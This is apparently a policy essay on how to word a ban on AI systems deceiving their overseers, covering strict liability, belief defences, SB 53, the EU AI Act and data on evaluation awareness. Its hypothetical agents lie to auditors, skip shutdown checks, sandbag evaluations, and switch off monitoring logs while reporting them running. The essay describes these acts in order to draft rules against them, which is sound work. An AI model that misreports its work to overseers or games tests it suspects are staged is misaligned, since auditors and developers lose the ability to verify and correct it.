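# Strict liability or a belief defence in bans on AI systems deceiving their overseers

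## Bans on deceiving overseers, and systems that think they are being tested

A ban on deceiving overseers would forbid an AI system from misleading the developer, appointed evaluator or regulator entitled to check or correct it. Researchers and campaigners have proposed it as one of several "red lines" for AI, meaning limits on behaviour or use that nobody may cross whatever the benefit. Developers routinely test their systems in made-up situations, and a system can mistake a real situation for a made-up one. This makes the ban difficult to draft in a way that ordinary rules against lying seldom are.

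Suppose an AI developer uses an agent, a model that carries out long tasks with little supervision, to prepare a new model for release. The agent must check that the new model stops working when an operator sends the shutdown command, but it skips this step. During a real audit, an outside auditor appointed by a regulator asks the agent whether it ran the check. The agent answers that it did and that the new model passed, and the auditor approves the release. Weeks later, an engineer reads the agent's stated reasoning, the text in which a model works through a task before acting. The agent had noted that the auditor's message looked artificial, that the audit was probably staged, and that a confirmation was the expected reply.

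Did the agent break the rule? It had the facts about the check right and was wrong only about who was asking. Under strict wording, a false statement that reaches a real overseer is a breach whatever the system believed, so the answer is yes. Under belief-sensitive wording, a sincere belief that the audit was a test excuses the statement, so the answer depends on whether the stated reasoning reflects such a belief. A drafter has to choose between these wordings or find something better between them. ("Belief" is shorthand here. A system has a test belief if it treats its situation as a test, simulation or fiction, and nobody needs a theory of machine minds to use the term.)

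### Red lines, and why deception gets one of its own

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, separates limits on how people may use AI from limits on how AI systems may behave. A ban on mass surveillance of public spaces is a limit on use, because it forbids people to deploy a system for that purpose even if the system is capable of it. A limit on behaviour, such as the ban on deceiving overseers, means that the system must be designed never to do the forbidden thing, even when a user orders it to.

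In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, Stuart Russell and other members of an expert council expect regulators to enforce limits on how AI is used mainly through penalties after the event, but to enforce limits on how it behaves partly through requirements that developers must meet before deployment. A ban on deceiving overseers therefore has to be usable both by an engineer who must show in advance that a system will comply and by an adjudicator who must decide afterwards whether it did.

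Russell and the other council members want a red line to be clear enough to measure, to forbid something obviously unacceptable, and to apply consistently across contexts. Clarity and consistency favour strict wording, because a rule that depends on what a system believed about its situation is harder to apply and can treat the same words differently in different cases. Obvious unacceptability favours a belief defence, at least a little, since most people do not call an actor a liar for lines she spoke on what she believed was a stage. None of the council's nine sample red lines covers deceiving overseers; the closest is a ban on impersonating a human.

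The OECD site's essay recommends that drafters define conduct that is definitely acceptable and conduct that is definitely unacceptable, then use case studies to shrink the grey area between them. A system's false answer to a real auditor it believes is fake falls in that grey area.

*Position: Preparing for AI Systems That Deceive Developers* (Duan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, makes the fullest argument for a separate ban on deception. It argues that deceiving developers deserves priority because it disables the means of finding every other fault. Before release, developers rely on evaluations, and a system that games them can hide an ability to help with biological or cyber attacks, or a tendency to resist shutdown. The developer then releases it without the safeguards it would have added. After release, developers rely on monitoring,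 and a system that can evade the monitor can do harm undetected. Regulators can be misled too, because much of what they know about a system comes from its developer. And where developers use AI systems to design and evaluate their successors, as in the invented case, a mistake about one model can carry over into the next.

Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for these dangers is uneven. Independent replications support the claim that systems game evaluations. Experiments have shown systems resisting their training, but only in constrained set-ups. When they wrote, evasion of control after release was mostly a forecast. Events have since moved some way towards that forecast. The leaders who signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) refer to recent cases of AI systems circumventing testing safeguards and gaining unauthorised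 access to real systems. However, a system can get round a safeguard without misleading the people who put it there.

### A definition of deception without intent

Duan and colleagues define deception as behaviour that "systematically induces false beliefs" in ways that serve some outcome other than telling the truth. Unlike the ordinary meaning of the word, this does not require an intent to mislead. It covers systems that scheme, systems that flatter users because training rewarded flattery, and systems that repeat falsehoods from their training data. Duan and colleagues chose this definition partly because observers often cannot tell whether a deceptive pattern comes from the pursuit of a goal, from a mistaken belief or from chance. In every case, the developer ends up acting on false beliefs about the system.

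The agent in the invented case seems to be a deceiver under this definition, because its answer gave the auditor a false belief and served a purpose other than informing her. But "systematically" suggests a pattern, and the agent answered only one question. A drafter who borrows the definition has to decide whether a single false statement is enough.

The definition also cannot settle the choice of wording by itself. Duan and colleagues wrote it to guide research and engineering, where it makes sense to set motive aside, not to decide who has broken a rule. They also consider motive themselves. They regard strategic deception as the most worrying kind because a system that pursues a goal may adapt to avoid detection.

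Duan and colleagues also answer sceptics who compare talk of AI deception to the ape-language research of the 1970s, in which they say researchers read human intentions into animal behaviour. These sceptics argue that a model that seems to lie may only be following cues in its prompt or playing a role. Duan and colleagues reply that a role-played deception can compromise the safety process as surely as a strategic one. That seems right about the harm, but supporters of the two wordings disagree about whether a role-played deception also breaches the ban.

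### Tests that look real

Developers test a system before release in two broad ways. Capability evaluations measure what it can do, including things nobody wants it to do. Alignment evaluations measure what it tends to do when it has a choice, and they are of little use if the system can tell it is being tested. Duan and colleagues cite causal evidence that current models behave better when they believe they are being evaluated.

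Testers respond with staged tests, which are made to look real, to see whether a system will misbehave. They might give the system a company mailbox, a plausible task and a chance to break a rule while apparently unobserved. Researchers call this a honeypot. If the system breaks the rule, the testers learn something they would not have learned from a questionnaire, and no real person is harmed.

Testing a system for deception depends on the system not noticing the test. Evaluation awareness is a system's ability or tendency to tell that someone is testing it, and Duan and colleagues call it a precondition for gaming an evaluation. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have all reported signs of it in their models' stated reasoning. Duan and colleagues cite work in which it grew predictably with model size.

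A system that cannot always tell tests from reality may mistake a test for reality, as the designers of a staged test hope it will. It may also mistake reality for a test, as the agent did with the auditor, and then its false statement reaches someone who will act on it. How often this happens has to be measured, but making tests lifelike plausibly contributes to it, since a system that has met many convincing fakes has less reason to treat a convincing situation as real.

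A false answer to a fictional auditor misleads nobody if the testers know the auditor is fictional. A drafter can exempt that situation with a context exception, which depends on whether a test was actually under way, not on what the system believed. Strict and belief-sensitive wording give different results when a system mistakes a real audit for a test.

A loosely drafted excuse could cover much more than that. Suppose a system deliberately underperforms on a capability evaluation so as to seem harmless. It correctly believes it is being tested, so an excuse for everything a system does in that belief would cover it. But the evaluator is a real overseer who needs a true result, and gaming evaluations is one of the forms of deception that worry Duan and colleagues most. To exclude such cases, the excuse would have to require the narrower belief that no real overseer is relying on the answer.

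### Strict liability and the mental element

Lawyers have long argued over when a mistaken belief should excuse someone who breaks a rule. Under strict liability, a person is responsible for what she did, whatever she knew or intended. Speeding is a strict liability offence in many countries, so a driver who does 60 in a 50 zone is guilty even if she sincerely misread the sign.

Theft, by contrast, requires dishonesty, so a man who takes a stranger's umbrella from a restaurant stand, thinking it is his own, is not a thief. A rule's mental element, which criminal lawyers call *mens rea*, is what the rule requires a person to have known, believed or intended. The man must still give the umbrella back, so deciding that someone broke the rule (the breach finding) is separate from deciding who must put things right and at what cost.

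Both examples fit AI systems imperfectly. The driver who misread the sign also pays the fine. In the invented case, the agent holds the mistaken belief, but any fine would fall on a company whose staff may not have shared it. An excuse based on the system's belief would then protect a company that did not share that belief, and strict wording could penalise a company for a mistake that none of its employees made.

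The best reason for strict wording is that a false statement misleads the auditor just as much if the system sincerely believes it is being tested. She approves the same unchecked model, and if the model's shutdown command does not work, the system's sincerity will not help the operator who sends it. A rule meant to protect what overseers know should apply whenever they are misled. Under strict wording, the adjudicator also does not have to decide what the system believed, which may be impossible to determine reliably. She needs to establish only what the system stated, that it was false and that it reached a real overseer.

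The best reason for belief-sensitive wording is that the same false sentence can point to different faults. A system that lies to someone it believes is a real auditor is prepared to work against oversight, while one that plays along with what it believes is a script has misread its situation. The second fault can also be dangerous, but it needs a different fix, and a regulator who records both as deception can't tell which systems will knowingly work against their overseers. Another reason is fairness. The OECD site's essay concedes that developers of current language models probably cannot prove that their systems will stay within a given red line, so strict wording would sometimes catch developers who had taken every available precaution.

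### No international ban so far

No binding international ban on AI systems deceiving their overseers appears to exist as of late November 2026, but there have been calls for red lines. In 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings on the dangers of advanced AI, called for one against systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they would cross other red lines. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, cites deceptive behaviour that some advanced systems have already shown and urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026.

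Experts who have tried to fill in the detail have tended not to address plain false statements. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records a closed session in London in December 2025, where 76 people from 16 countries discussed what AI should never do. Participants named deception in pursuit of hidden objectives as an unacceptable risk, but the red lines they discussed under that heading would ban self-modification, access to money and computing infrastructure, and secret communication between systems. None of these would cover the agent that gave the auditor a false answer. The organisers add that the ideas had notable support but were not a consensus.

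Governments have concentrated on testing and reporting. In a September 2026 call, world leaders asked for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with sufficient access, and they asked UN members to explore a new international institution. The call sets no red line and is not binding, and neither the United States nor China was among its 22 signatories, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*.

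The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on Government.nl and signed by nine governments and nine companies on 9 November, goes further on evaluation. Its developer signatories commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to supporting independent evaluation where appropriate. These duties of candour apply to companies, and the declaration has no provision for a company that answers honestly while its system gives an evaluator a false account.

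Agreement on anything stricter does not look close. At talks in Shenzhen in November, President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while President Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Days later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Even if they meet that date, the framework will come almost a year after the campaigners' deadline, and a general framework need not contain any red lines.

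The European Union's AI Act contains binding bans on certain kinds of harmful manipulation and deception. The essay on the OECD site classes these bans as limits on how people use AI. On that reading, they don't settle what an AI system may tell its own auditor. Anyone choosing between strict and belief-sensitive wording therefore has to argue from proposals, one US state statute and analogies with older law.

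## Writing the clause: which of the system's beliefs count

A ban on deceiving overseers has to specify what counts as a statement, what makes it false, when it reaches a real overseer, how important its subject must be and what, if anything, the system must have believed. Lawyers call these the elements of a rule, and an adjudicator has to establish all of them before finding a breach. Supporters of strict and belief-sensitive wording disagree about the last one, the mental element, but careless drafting of the other four can decide their dispute.

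In its ordinary sense, "statement" does not cover a system misleading an auditor by deleting a log, leaving a failed check out of a summary or underperforming on purpose. A drafter who wants to include such conduct has to add omissions and altered records to the clause. Falsity is simpler, because the adjudicator compares the statement with the facts and ignores what the system believed.

A statement can reach an overseer indirectly. A system might write a false log entry that an engineer reads a month later, or give a false answer to an automated monitor whose summary goes to a regulator. Both should count, since a real overseer acts on the result. The clause need not require that the overseer believed the statement, because a lie that an auditor detected would then not breach it.

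The importance element keeps trivial errors, such as a wrong date in a greeting, from triggering an investigation. A workable threshold is whether the statement could affect an overseer's decision to check, correct or approve an AI system.

### Two model clauses

The two clauses below are illustrations and come from no existing law or proposal. The first uses strict wording:

> An AI system must not make a false statement that reaches a real overseer and could affect the overseer's decision to check, correct or approve an AI system. Such a statement is a breach whatever the system believed.

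The belief-sensitive version keeps the first sentence and replaces the second:

> Such a statement is not a breach if the system sincerely believed that it was in a test, simulation or fiction and that no real overseer would rely on the statement.

Under the belief-sensitive clause, the agent that skipped the shutdown check has a defence if it believed that no real person would rely on its answer. In its stated reasoning, the agent concluded only that the situation was "probably staged", and the clause does not specify how confident a system must be.

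The belief-sensitive clause also has a worse flaw. A second agent might open the wrong log file, conclude in good faith that the check ran, and tell the auditor so. It knows that the auditor is real, so it can't plead that it believed it was being tested, and it is in breach. The clause therefore excuses the agent that knowingly gave a false answer but not the one that made an honest mistake. Hardly anyone would want that result, but a drafter gets it if she writes "belief" into the clause without deciding which belief she means.

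### Belief about the content and belief about the context

The first agent was wrong about the context, since it believed the auditor was not real, while the second was wrong about the content of its statement, since it believed the check had run. If the clause is strict about both kinds of mistake, both agents are in breach. If it excuses mistakes about content but not about context, only the first agent is in breach, which is probably the result most people would expect from a ban on deception.

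Definitions of deception in AI research usually cover content and omit context. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates a definition by Ward and colleagues, under which one agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other believes the proposition although it is false, and the deceiver does not believe it to be true. The last condition concerns the deceiver's belief about content, but no condition requires the deceiver to believe that its target is real.

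However, the word "intentionally" can make context relevant again. The first agent could argue that it never intended to cause a decision, because it thought nobody was there to make one. The paper drops intention when it adapts the definition to algorithms. Under the new definition, a deceptive algorithm causes its target to accept a falsehood and does not operate as though the falsehood were true. The first agent fits that description whatever it believed about the auditor.

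The condition that the deceiver "does not believe" the proposition also suits this purpose better than the more familiar requirement that a speaker know her statement to be false. A language model may report that a check passed because such reports usually end that way, without having formed a view on whether it did. An overseer has good reason to want the rule to cover that report, and the "does not believe" condition would cover it where a knowledge requirement would not.

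Like Duan and colleagues, *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the research, defines deception without requiring intent. Under its definition, a system deceives when its signals lead a receiver to form false beliefs and to act in ways that benefit the system. This is close to strict wording, but a drafter who wants a strict clause should leave out the benefit requirement. To show what the first agent gained from its answer, an adjudicator would have to work out what the agent was trying to achieve, and strict wording is meant to avoid that inquiry.

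Older law on false statements offers a tested way to separate content from context. Esmail Yermian, the defendant in the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Yermian* (1984), worked for a defence contractor and needed a security clearance. On the paperwork he left out a mail fraud conviction and listed two employers he had never worked for. He admitted knowing that these answers were false. His only defence was that he had not known they would go to a federal agency.

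The court ruled against him five to four. The statute punished anyone who "knowingly and willfully" made a false statement in a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The majority held that those adverbs applied to making the false statement, not to the agency's involvement. The appeals court had held that they applied to the agency's involvement too. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 913 Department or Agency*, the majority's rule also holds under the 1996 version of the statute.

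Australian legislators made the same split explicit. Section 137.1 of the Commonwealth Criminal Code, quoted in Potts Lawyers' *False or misleading information*, requires that a person know the information is false or misleading. But the section imposes absolute liability as to who received it, which in Australian law rules out even a defence of reasonable mistake. If a drafter states which element each mental requirement applies to, courts don't have to decide which parts of the clause an adverb modifies.

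*Yermian* supports strictness about context less firmly than it first appears to. The trial judge told the jury to convict only if Yermian knew or should have known that a government agency would receive the information, so the court was not punishing someone who had no way of knowing. Yermian was also lying to somebody on any version of the facts, since he meant his employer to believe the answers, and his mistake was about which real reader would see them. An agent that believes it is being tested thinks no real reader will rely on its answer, so on its own version of the facts it deceives nobody.

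Yermian also argued that the majority's reading would make the statute a "trap for the unwary". The court replied that this could not override the words Congress had chosen. Someone drafting a new rule can't give that reply, because she chooses the words.

### Four combinations of fact and belief

The rest of the comparison covers only cases where the system knows its statement is false, so only context is in dispute. The situation may be real or a test, and the system may believe it is either. In the test rows of the table, the auditor is fictional and the testers know the true facts because they invented them. "Context exception" means strict wording with an exemption for actual tests. The last column shows a rule under which only the system's belief about its situation matters.

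| Actual situation | System's belief | Strict wording | Belief-sensitive wording | Context exception | Belief alone decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | Breach | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Real | Test | Breach | Excused | Breach | No breach |
| Test | Real | Breach if test staff count as overseers reached | Breach if test staff count as overseers reached | No breach | Breach |
| Test | Test | Breach if test staff count as overseers reached | Excused | No breach | No breach |

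Some entries are conditional because of the word "reaches". A fictional auditor is not an overseer, but the real staff who read what the system told her are, because they work for the developer or for an appointed evaluator. The system's false statement has therefore reached an overseer. Read literally, the strict clause covers every lie in every test, including tests designed to provoke lies. The belief-sensitive clause, also read literally, gives the same results as a rule based only on the system's belief.

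One more sentence would prevent this:

> A statement made in a test does not reach an overseer merely because people who know the staged facts read it.

This narrow context exception depends on what the readers know, not on whether somebody has labelled the exercise a test. Staff who invented an auditor and a skipped check for a test are not misled when the system lies about the check. But a system that deliberately fails a capability evaluation and then reports that it tried its best has misled staff who did not know what it could do, and the added sentence does not protect it.

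The hardest row is the third, in which a system lies in a test that it mistakes for a real audit. The lie misleads nobody, but the system would presumably have given a real auditor the same answer. Criminal law has a similar problem with a man who buys flour believing it is cocaine, and many legal systems convict him of an attempt. By that reasoning, the lie should be a breach, since the system did everything a successful deceiver does and failed only because the testers had set up the situation.

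The ban exists to protect what overseers know, and in this case they know more than before, because the lie has shown them how the system behaves. The analogy would work if the ban were instead meant to judge the system. A breach finding would also fall on the developer whose test was good enough to expose the lie, which gives it a reason to run weaker tests. It makes more sense to treat the lie as strong evidence that the system will breach the ban in real use, and to attach duties to that evidence, such as fixing the fault or reporting it, without calling the lie itself a breach.

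A rule that depends only on what the system believes also gives the wrong result in the second row. A system that mistook every real auditor for a fake could mislead all of them without breaching the rule.

### Texts that look to effect

The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which scientists issued in Beijing through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), avoids the mental element by restricting what a system is able to do. Under its red line on deception, no system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other red lines. Those cover replicating or improving itself without approval, seeking power, assisting weapon development and carrying out serious cyberattacks.

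This wording has no mental element and no exemption for tests, and it doesn't require that anything false be stated. A system that misled its designers with carefully chosen truths would cross the line. Because the wording prohibits the ability to mislead, it also changes the status of the third row of the table. A system that reliably fools people in tests has shown that ability, so the test result can prove that it crossed the line before there is a real victim.

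The same wording does not cover the agent with the shutdown check. The agent gave one false answer, which is not a consistent pattern, and the answer concerned another model's shutdown command, not the agent's own tendency to cross a red line. The phrase "able to" could also cover too much, because it could include a system that can mislead its designers but never does. As systems become more persuasive, that could include most of them. The scientists wanted developers to demonstrate in advance that their systems would not cross the lines, and it would be much easier to show that a system does not mislead people than to show that it could not.

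Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act applies to conduct, not ability. It prohibits companies and other organisations from marketing, putting into service or using a system that deploys certain techniques "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people. The distortion must impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

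The word "or" means that an effect is enough. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* state that intent is not required and that the ban can cover systems that deceive people without any human having meant them to. The article's phrase "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" raises the *Yermian* question of how far an adverb reaches. The Commission lists purposefully manipulative techniques and deceptive techniques separately and explains the deceptive kind by objective or effect, so on its reading "purposefully" does not apply to "deceptive". The guidelines are not binding, so a court could disagree.

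Although the rule is about how people use AI, one of the Commission's examples of a deceptive technique also comes close to the deception of overseers. In it, a system learns to recognise an evaluation, suspends its unwanted behaviour and resumes it afterwards. The Commission calls this particularly dangerous because it defies human oversight. The system correctly believes that it is being tested, so the belief-sensitive clause would excuse it too if the clause did not also require the system to believe that no real overseer is relying on the statement.

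The Commission is more lenient about mistakes of content. A generative system that incidentally produces falsehoods may fall outside the ban, particularly if the provider has warned users about its limitations, has built in safeguards and does not intend the system for sensitive fields such as health or elections. The agent that read the wrong log might benefit from this. The agent that knew it had skipped the check would have a much weaker claim, because its answer was not accidental. Even then, a prosecutor would have to show that significant harm had occurred or was reasonably likely, and the Commission wants the prohibitions read narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

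### California's exemption for evaluations

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53, 2025) requires developers of the largest AI models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. One is a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The bill makes this deception reportable but doesn't forbid it. The other three kinds of incident all require death, injury or some other harm. For deception, it is enough that the model acted "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

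That is still a high bar, because a catastrophic risk means the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The agent with the shutdown check would probably fall outside the provision anyway, because it misled an outside auditor and the provision covers only deception of the developer. A drafter who borrows the text to protect evaluators and regulators has to add them.

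The legislature wrote no mental element into the definition, although "to subvert" leaves some room for argument. If those words require a purpose, a developer could claim that a model had no purpose of subverting anything because it thought it was playing along with a script. If they describe only what the techniques did, the model's belief that it was being tested is irrelevant. A drafter can remove the ambiguity by writing "that subvert" instead of "to subvert".

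The exemption for tests is clearer about belief. It covers deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so it depends on the purpose of the test and not on what the model thought. That makes it a context exception, but a test's purpose is a poor guide to whether anyone was misled.

A model being evaluated for hacking skill might switch off a monitoring log and tell the staff that the log is running. The exemption does not apply, because the evaluation was not designed to elicit deception, so the developer must report the incident if the risk is serious enough. That seems right, because real staff were relying on a false account. In a test of office work at a simulated company, the model might unexpectedly lie to a simulated security team. The exemption does not apply here either, for the same reason, although the staff know that the team is invented and nobody is misled.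 The developer would have to argue that lying to a fictional team is not deception "against the frontier developer". Training exercises raise the same difficulty, since a training run is not obviously an evaluation.

The exemption can also cover too much. Suppose the model lies to the engineers running a test designed to elicit deception, but about something they had not staged, such as whether it copied files out of the test environment. The developer could argue that the lie need not be reported because it happened in the context of the right kind of evaluation. An exemption based on who knew the staged facts works better in all these cases, though it is harder to apply where only an automated grader reads the transcripts.

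A model's lie in a well-designed staged test is therefore not a reportable incident in California, however alarming it is. Some of that information may still become public, because developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new frontier model. But this duty is weaker than a duty to report within 15 days, and developers have some discretion over what the summaries include.

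California's *Labor Code section 1107*, which protects whistleblowers at AI developers, uses the same wording but applies it to a wider class of models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, repeats both the definition of the incident and the exemption, so it has the same gaps. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

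New York did change the reporting duty. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning facts that establish a "reasonable belief" that one has. This means the developer's belief about the incident, not the model's belief about its situation. The penalties also apply to the company's own conduct, such as failing to report, and can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state has made the model's deception an offence.

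### A good-faith excuse, for companies only

A separate rule in SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It exempts statements "made in good faith" that were "reasonable under the circumstances". According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators added this exception among several amendments meant to address opponents' concerns. New York's RAISE Act has the same exception.

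The exception requires a belief to be both honest and reasonable, so a developer that sincerely believed something absurd would not qualify. But one commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary of the statute, guessed that it would be hard to prove in court that a company had failed to meet this standard. Another worried that any penalty for false statements would push companies to talk less about catastrophic risk. Someone pointed out in reply that the law requires companies to publish risk frameworks and assessments anyway, although, as the second commenter answered, that requirement does not cover interviews and blog posts.

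If the exception for honest errors of fact were extended from companies to AI systems without change, it could become a defence for knowingly false answers to real auditors. Drafters might want to reuse it because it is familiar and legislators have already accepted it. For companies, though, it almost entirely excuses mistakes about the content of a statement, since a company does not usually suspect that the regulator it is dealing with isn't real. An AI system that has been through many lifelike tests may suspect this, and its developer's lawyers could argue that the suspicion was reasonable under the circumstances.

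## How often systems take real situations for tests, and what they do then

The choice between strict and belief-sensitive wording matters only when a system mistakes a real overseer for a fake one and tells her something false. If that almost never happens, a drafter might as well choose whichever wording is easier to enforce, but if it happens often, the belief-sensitive clause could excuse much of the conduct the ban is meant to stop. Researchers' figures for how often systems believe they are being tested range from about one conversation in several thousand to more than half, largely because the researchers counted different things in different settings.

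### Ordinary conversations

The best evidence from real use comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, who work at OpenAI, wanted to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. They removed identifying details from ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. The forecast would be less reliable if the model could tell that the conversation was simulated, so they compared GPT-5.2 in real traffic, in simulated conversations and in traditional tests, which included maths and coding benchmarks and scenarios that tempt a model to scheme or cheat.

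The study used three measures. First, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and judged whether it came from real use or from an evaluation. Second, a monitor searched the model's stated reasoning for explicit claims that it was in an alignment evaluation. Third, another monitor looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about the oversight process itself.

| Measure | Real ChatGPT traffic | Traditional tests |
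|---|---|---|
| A separate copy labels the transcript an evaluation | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's reasoning states that it is in an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 1.20% to 26.80% in alignment tests, none detected in capability tests |
| The model's reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The simulated conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic on all three measures, so before releasing a model, a developer can roughly estimate how often it will mistake ordinary use for a test.

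The second row matters most for a belief defence, because a developer's lawyer would point to a stated belief. A rate of 0.018% is about one in 5,600. The copy behind the 5.38% in the first row was answering a direct question about a finished transcript, so that figure measures an ability to spot tests rather than a belief the model held while working. Many of the copy's errors were also understandable, mostly involving users who were informally testing the model or wanted help with school assignments.

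Williams and colleagues also counted false statements in real traffic, which allows a rough upper limit on the share that a belief defence could excuse. If every reply with a voiced test belief also contained a particular kind of falsehood, the excusable share of those falsehoods would equal the rate of test belief divided by the rate of the falsehood. The true share is probably lower, since some of those replies were presumably honest. The paper's automated graders found a voiced test belief in 10.3 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2 and 2.2 of every 100,000 from the later GPT-5.4. These rates give the limits below.

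| Kind of falsehood | GPT-5.2, per 100,000 replies | Upper limit on share excused | GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies | Upper limit on share excused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicates is untrue | 267.7 | 3.8% | 322.3 | 0.7% |
| Claiming to have finished work it has not done | 256.0 | 4.0% | 259.1 | 0.8% |
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 15.8% | 206.8 | 1.1% |

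The agent that skipped the shutdown check belongs in the second row. In around 96% of such claims by GPT-5.2, and over 99% by GPT-5.4, the model never said it believed it was being tested, so both clauses would have treated those claims the same way. The 15.8% is high because GPT-5.2 seldom misreported its tools, and nothing in the data suggests that it did so because it believed it was being tested.

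These limits are less exact than they look. The monitor in the earlier comparison found that GPT-5.2 voiced a belief that it was being tested in 18 of every 100,000 samples. Using that figure would raise all of the model's limits by about three-quarters. Neither count includes cases where the model acted on such a belief without voicing it. The sample also leaves out ChatGPT Enterprise, coding agents and OpenAI's own staff, so it probably contains very few overseers.

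### Why an audit may look more like a test

Unlike ordinary users, auditors ask about unusual, high-stakes work, often in technical language. There is evidence that both the subject matter and the language make models more likely to take a conversation for a test.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute gave four models the role of a research assistant inside an AI company. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Another model simulated the users and tools. The assistant had to help improve, change or monitor an AI model, and each task gave it a chance to sabotage the work.

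The institute measured both unprompted evaluation awareness, where a model brings up the possibility of a test by itself, and prompted awareness, where it can pick out a test when asked. Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with reasoning. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. GPT-5 never did, but the institute could not read its reasoning.

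A belief defence would come up very often if real audits produced rates like these, but a model can mention a test without believing it is in one. The count includes passing hypotheticals and suspicions of a social engineering attack (an attempt to trick the model into doing something harmful), and the models often went on to reason confidently as if the situation were real. All the scenarios were tests, so a model that suspected one was right. The institute found no confirmed sabotage, so its results cannot show whether suspicion made sabotage more or less likely.

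The results for prompted awareness are more worrying for real audits. The institute asked the models to tell its simulations apart from real sessions in which its staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On everyday coding tasks, the models performed close to chance, and the best, Opus 4.5, reached only 62%. They recognised the sabotage scenarios much more easily, often because the work seemed unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues call this task-driven awareness and expect the same tasks to trigger it in real use. An auditor who asks whether a shutdown command works is doing what safety tests imitate, so the low rates from ChatGPT may not predict how often a system would mistake her audit for a test.

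*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a conference abstract, also reports that awareness of being tested depends more on how plausible the task is than on how realistic the scenario looks. Most of the open-weight models it surveyed, whose parameters anyone can download, voiced almost no awareness. Removing instructions that prompted models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models, so a developer has some control over how readily its system suspects a test.

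Writing style also affects how often models take a conversation for a test. For *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write 100 pairs of paragraphs, one in the style of an AI researcher and one in the style of an ordinary user, and combined them with programming questions. They told open-weight models that they were helping a real user and that the conversation was not a test, then asked them whether it was an evaluation. The models answered yes in 15% to 55% of exchanges, depending on the model and the style. Researcher-style writing raised the rate by 13 to 27 percentage points.

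Models that reason at length before answering were even more likely to take prompts for tests. In a second experiment with 240 prompts, the reasoning version of Kimi-K2 labelled 78.2% of them evaluations, against 50.0% for the version without reasoning. For one Qwen model, the rate rose from 11.7% without reasoning to 42.5% with it. The prompts that looked most like tests listed every relevant consideration in a single dense paragraph, whereas people with a real problem tend to describe it bit by bit. An auditor's questionnaire would also look like a test by that standard.

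The 15% to 55% doesn't measure how often the models were mistaken, because the prompts were synthetic, with no real user. It doesn't measure their confidence either, because they had to choose between two labels. The question also raised the possibility of a test, so the models probably voiced suspicions that they otherwise would not have.

It is also unclear whether systems increasingly believe they are being tested. Bharadwaj describes on the Alignment Forum *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (2026), in which Aranguri and Bloom found that newer open-weight models more often said they thought they were being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), they also found that extending only the last stage of one model's training roughly doubled the rate. That stage was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. But the rate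 fell between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and it was lower in Opus 4.5 than in the slightly older Sonnet 4.5. Drafting a clause around any one model's figure would be a mistake.

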